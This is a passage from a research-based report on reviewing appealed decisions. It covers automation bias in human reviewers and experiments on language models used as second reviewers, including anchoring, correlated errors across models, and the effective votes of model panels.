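It is easier to ask reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the suggestion. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures have reduced automation bias in some one-off tasks, but three of them failed in an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. The dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

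Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Clinicians who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

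This trial is weak evidence against having reviewers judge an appeal before they see the first answer. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the AI alone scored 87% against 75% for unaided clinicians, so moving towards its answer usually helped. That may not hold in an appeal, where the first answer may well be wrong.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of requiring reasons for agreement. The trial in Pakistan graded doctors on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, and the planted errors still lowered their scores, so having to give reasons does not fully protect against wrong suggestions. But there is a good argument for making agreement take as much work as disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when correcting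 took extra effort. A form that lets a reviewer uphold a refusal with one click but requires a page of writing to reverse it creates the same obstacle. Making it equally hard to uphold a refusal would add some time to every upheld case.

More time may help less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often specialists gave in to wrong advice, but it made their errors larger. These findings are descriptive because the study had too little usable data for a formal test. In Los Angeles, the unaided law students rejected 8 of 11 seriously defective cases, while the court had rejected none of the six such cases in a sample of 92. The students had ten minutes instead of about four, but they also had a checklist and recent training, so time alone may not explain the difference.

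Warnings have more direct support. In three experiments on medical decisions, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with AI recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy rate and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, but the trial did not separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light requires running three more models for every case, and it could mislead doctors if those models make the same mistake as the first.

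Test cases hidden among real ones show whether reviewers catch errors during ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how Houston's crime laboratory makes them. Managers in the firearms section fire guns from the laboratory's own collection to produce bullets and cartridge cases. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, they match the packaging, submission process and type of offence to those of the cases police usually send. A benefits office could similarly insert files in which the refusal contains a deliberate error.

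The test is informative only if it includes enough cases and they are hard enough. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018), Dutch examiners reached 53 conclusions in seeded cases, and none was misleading. That is a good result, but examiners with a 5% error rate would still make no mistakes in 53 conclusions about one time in 15. Error rates also depend on how difficult the cases are. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on a common commercial firearms test are usually 1% or less, but that false matches reached nearly 20% on a 2023 version. Seeded cases also take skilled staff time to make, and they improve later decisions only if managers act on the results.

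### How appeals differ from the experiments

Deference does more damage in appeals because more of the suggestions are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong suggestions. If software is right 93% of the time, like the Los Angeles assistant, it will make 70 wrong suggestions in 1,000 first decisions, and reviewers will miss 28 of them. If half of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong, the same reviewers will miss 200. They might check more carefully if they knew that half were wrong, but few organisations know how many of their own refusals are wrong.

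The people in these experiments also had little to lose by disagreeing. The law students received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. An employee who reviews decisions may have a daily quota, a manager who asks about reversals, or a hundred similar files waiting, like the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches. The trials were also too short to show what happens after months of this work. Reviewers might learn where the first decision-maker tends to go wrong, or they might stop checking for errors.

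None of the experiments included an appellant. An appellant who writes that the assessor met her on a good day gives the reviewer a competing answer and a reason to doubt the first one. Her letter could make the reviewer much less likely to repeat the refusal, but it could have very little effect if the reviewer expects every appellant to object, or reads the refusal first and then looks for flaws in the letter. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same files with and without the appellant's argument, and by changing which document they read first.

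Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. It should show how staff use the assistant under a real caseload, but most defendants in those cases will still not have given their side.

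## Experiments with language models as second reviewers

Human reviewers are slow and tend to defer to the first answer, so an organisation may prefer to have a language model review appeals, as Meta already does to some extent. The organisation can ask the same model again, give the file to that model in a new session, use a different model, or take a vote among several models.

Few of the experiments on these four designs used real appeals. In most, models graded answers, looked for planted mistakes or applied refund rules, and many of the models were weaker than today's. The results are still useful because the researchers usually had correct answers to check the models against, which an appeals office rarely has.

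### Asking the same model again

A model that receives the same file twice usually gives the same answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Four made the same decision every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time.

Models that write text vary more in their answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four of them choose the better of two answers and repeat each choice ten times, with the randomness setting at zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. With more randomness, the two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of theirs.

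Random changes in a model's answer do not reliably correct errors. Suppose an insurer reruns its model on 1,000 appealed refusals, half of them wrong, and the answer changes at random in 5% of cases. The rerun corrects 25 wrong refusals and reverses 25 right ones. The insurer can report a reversal rate of 5%, but 500 of its decisions are still wrong.

In practice, the changes occur mostly in close cases. In cases where Ayyagari's main model changed its verdict at least once, it did so about 40% of the time, close to a coin toss. A rerun can undo bad luck in these cases. If a model approves a file on nine runs out of ten and the applicant happens to get the one refusal, she will probably win on appeal. But two conflicting answers aren't enough to tell whether she was unlucky the first time or has a file that the model nearly always refuses.

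Reruns also favor people who appeal repeatedly. A person whose file the model approves on 30% of runs has an 83% chance of at least one approval in five attempts, while someone with an identical file who asks once will probably be rejected. It would be fairer to run the model ten times on every file before the first decision and send files with mixed answers to a human reviewer. That would find the close cases, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

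Asking a model to reconsider its answer in the same conversation differs slightly from a rerun, because the model also reads its first answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 models, points out that reconsideration without new evidence may correct a mistake or spoil a correct answer, so both have to be counted. In *The Follow-Up Effect* by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), a bare request to reconsider changed at most 1.9% of correct refusals. This does not show that models would also keep incorrect refusals.

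*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides better evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. It gave 14 models the same errors twice, once in the user's message and once in the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own answer.

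Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, which shows that the models were able to correct more of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training examples in which the writer almost never corrects a mistake. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model. Training examples for reasoning models contain many more corrections, so newer models may do better.

However, most of these errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model may make a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge, in which case it will not recognise the mistake in anyone's work.

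### A new session, with or without the first answer

A model that reviews work in a new session sees only the work, without the earlier conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that this improved reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later audited the same data and excluded one run of uncertain origin. It scored reviews on a combined measure of how many planted errors they found and how many of their reports were right. After that exclusion, reviews in new sessions scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A repeated review in the original session scored only 21.7%.

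A new session also helps little if the file still contains the first answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. An older model had sorted the cases into three categories and got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then judged those 222 cases with and without the earlier label.

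| GPT-4.1's answer | Earlier label hidden | Earlier label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| The same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| The other wrong label | 12.6% | 7.2% |

Hiding the older model's label nearly doubled the number of corrections. Even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's mistake in about two-thirds of the cases. Anchoring on the label made the second review worse, but the larger problem was that both models misjudged the same messages in the same way.

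Showing a wrong label also led the model to abandon some correct judgements. GPT-4.1 correctly judged 167 of another 219 cases when it saw no label. When shown a wrong label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases, or 10%. An instruction to disregard earlier results cut this to 4% but didn't help in a separate test on numerical scores, so leaving the earlier result out is a better remedy.

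It is easier to hide the first decision from a model than from a person, because a model in a new session receives only the file. An appeals office could submit the file as if it were a new application, without mentioning the refusal.

The office should also be careful what it tells a model about the first decision-maker's record. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs drafted by another model, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures in a brief, but its instructions penalized every lookup and penalized missed errors much more heavily. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record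 as unverified reduced this only to 17.5%.

This was one model following the costs in its instructions, but an organisation could easily make the same mistake by giving the reviewer model the software's accuracy across all requests, which may be far higher than its accuracy on the refusals that people appeal.

### Past decisions as a guide

A refund desk or claims office may also give the model similar past cases to keep its decisions consistent. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the recorded outcomes of such cases affect a model's decisions. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request three times out of six when given no past cases, never when given three similar cases marked as denied, and every time when the same three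 were marked as approved.

Changing the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points across 65 borderline requests under the policies of nine companies and agencies. The rate rose by 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such effect. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria roughly halved the increase in its approval rate.

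An organisation's records are likely to contain wrong refusals that nobody appealed, like the thousands of unchallenged fraud findings in Michigan. If a model reads three of them before it decides a similar appeal, they become a reason to wrongly refuse that one too. An organisation that loses an appeal should therefore correct the stored outcomes of similar cases as well as the disputed one. Otherwise, the model may read refusals that the organisation now knows were wrong when it decides the next appeal.

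Deleting the outcomes of past cases but keeping the facts can still distort the review. Reading about past cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, by 13 to 41 points. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor compared with having no running water. Accurate outcomes could also do harm. On the requests that people had also judged, giving Opus and Sol similar cases with the right outcomes lowered their agreement with the human answer by 20 and 15 points, respectively.

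These effects are large partly because Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek decided both ways, and past cases that were near-copies of those requests. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved DeepSeek's decisions by about 6 points, which could be chance. The effects may also be much smaller for clear-cut appeals.

### Making the model check the facts

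In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. It failed to correct the figure only when it hadn't looked up such a line. This suggests that the procedure should require these checks instead of leaving them to the model.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* tested a language model as the second reviewer of appeals from sellers on an e-commerce platform. The model read the first reviewer's rejection along with the seller's evidence. When it decided directly from this material, it agreed with the human second reviewer in 70.8% of cases. The researchers then required it to tie each verification step, such as confirming that a supplier exists, to evidence in the file, and let it ask for more information instead of deciding when evidence was missing. Agreement rose to 87.5%, and to 95.8% when they added a structured record of how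 reviewers had corrected earlier mistakes. Adding similar past appeals as plain text lowered agreement to 63.0%.

The test was very small. The percentages fit 17, 21 and 23 matches out of 24, so the rise to 87.5% may rest on four appeals. The rise also reflects two changes at once, because the researchers counted a request for information as correct when the file lacked what the human reviewer had used. The test measured agreement with a human reviewer, who could also have been wrong.

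The later results are more encouraging. In four weeks of live use, the full system agreed with the human reviewers on 132 of 136 appeals. It granted 47 of the 48 appeals they granted and none they rejected. The system was shown the first rejection throughout, so including it doesn't necessarily lead the system to repeat it. The researchers did not test whether hiding the rejection would have helped.

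The option to ask for more information may be the most useful part for other organisations. When the clinic's notes are missing, the model can request them instead of guessing whether to uphold or reverse the decision, which gives the patient a chance to supply the fact that decides her case.

### A different model

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another company's model may repeat the first model's error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another benchmark, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

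Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that chooses the two best models available may therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be shared by both models.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a second model will repeat 60% of wrong refusals. In an appeal with two possible outcomes, two wrong models always agree. The figure is evidence that models share misconceptions, but for appeals it is more useful to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

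Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates, but a good candidate whom the models misjudge gains little by applying elsewhere.

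Models that work differently can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had a decision model called Jev and three language models mark essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors.

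This limits a common money-saving arrangement in which a cheap model decides most cases and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the stronger model, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that it would probably repeat them if they did. With the original language models as the second stage, the arrangement beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may be differences of convention, since most of the models marked more harshly than the human raters. An insurer's models could likewise share a strict interpretation of its policy.

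Song tested more directly whether a second model finds what the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together the two models found 85 (56.7%), whereas two separate Claude reviews combined found 64 (42.7%).

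The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined, so it may have been the better reviewer. Where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

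The experiment has other weaknesses:

- The 56.7% comes from one of the best pairings. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and across all the runs mixed pairs found 45% to 57%, against 30% to 43% for two Claude reviews.
- Software matched the reports to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's finds.
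- A report could count as a find because it named the right line, even if it described the wrong problem.
- Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

Only about three in ten of the reports matched a planted error. The software scored the rest as false alarms, although some may have described real faults. An organisation that reversed a refusal whenever either model objected would catch more mistakes but also reverse many sound decisions.

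### How many votes a panel is worth

A larger panel has the same difficulty, which a formula can quantify. Suppose *k* models with the same error rate vote. Let *r* be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if the models are always wrong together.

If the variance of one model's errors is *v*, the variance of the panel's average is the sum of *k* terms equal to *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) terms equal to *rv*, divided by *k*². That simplifies to (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). An average of *n* models with unrelated errors has a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the panel:

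effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average *r* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

| Models on the panel | Effective votes if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.391 |
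|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.391, a panel can't be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many models it includes. Finding models whose errors are less alike helps much more than adding models. Three models with a correlation of 0.1 are worth nearly as much as 100 with a correlation of 0.391.

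The nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimates that a panel of equally accurate models with independent errors would have scored about 94% on the first set. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from such estimates.

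All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them, or 9%. Unanimous wrong answers would have been extremely rare if the models' errors were independent, so even unanimity was weaker evidence than it appears. When nine models uphold a refusal, the patient may have received the equivalent of little more than two independent opinions.

The questions were chosen to be difficult, and people also disagree about them, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. The correlation could be different for insurance claims or banned accounts. Before paying for nine models, an organisation could calculate the correlation for its own decisions from a few hundred cases that independent experts have judged.

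### Why equally accurate models disagree

Models can share many errors and still disagree about particular people. Training data usually determine a model's answer for common kinds of applicant but not for unusual ones. Suppose a lender has few records of self-employed borrowers with high incomes and short credit histories. One model may give more weight to income and approve them, while another gives more weight to credit history and rejects them. Both fit the rest of the data equally well, so their overall accuracy is the same.

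The formula's correlation shows how the two facts fit together. Take two models that are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.391. When the first is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.391 × 0.9, or about 45%. In 1,000 decisions:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 845 | 55 |
| First model wrong | 55 | 45 |

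The models disagree in 110 cases, and each is right in half of them. If the organisation replaced all the first model's answers with the second model's, it would correct 55 mistakes and make 55 new ones, so a reversal by an equally accurate model is as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

The same second model could still be useful for appeals, because appellants have already singled out many of the wrong decisions. Suppose that half of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong and the rates in the table still apply. The second model would reverse about 275 of the wrong refusals and only about 30 of the correct ones. It would also uphold about 225 wrong refusals, and nobody could tell these from the correct refusals by looking at the models' answers.

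Disagreement is a good reason to look harder at a case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which draws on 1,500 trained models, reports that conflicting predictions can lead to inconsistent treatment of patients. It found that groups of models disagreed less and were more accurate when they could decline to answer. An appeals office could pass the unanswered cases to a person, or ask the appellant for the document that would settle the case.

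The person affected would also benefit from knowing that her case was close. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that developers measure how much equally good models disagree about each individual. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that refused applicants use this disagreement to challenge the decision, which they cannot do without such figures.

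Human reviewers might or might not even out these arbitrary differences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) ran a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models, to measure whether the choice of model affected who got in. An insurer or benefits office could run the same test on its appeals. If the choice of model changed the outcome, reviewers would be presenting an arbitrary result of the model's training as their own judgement.
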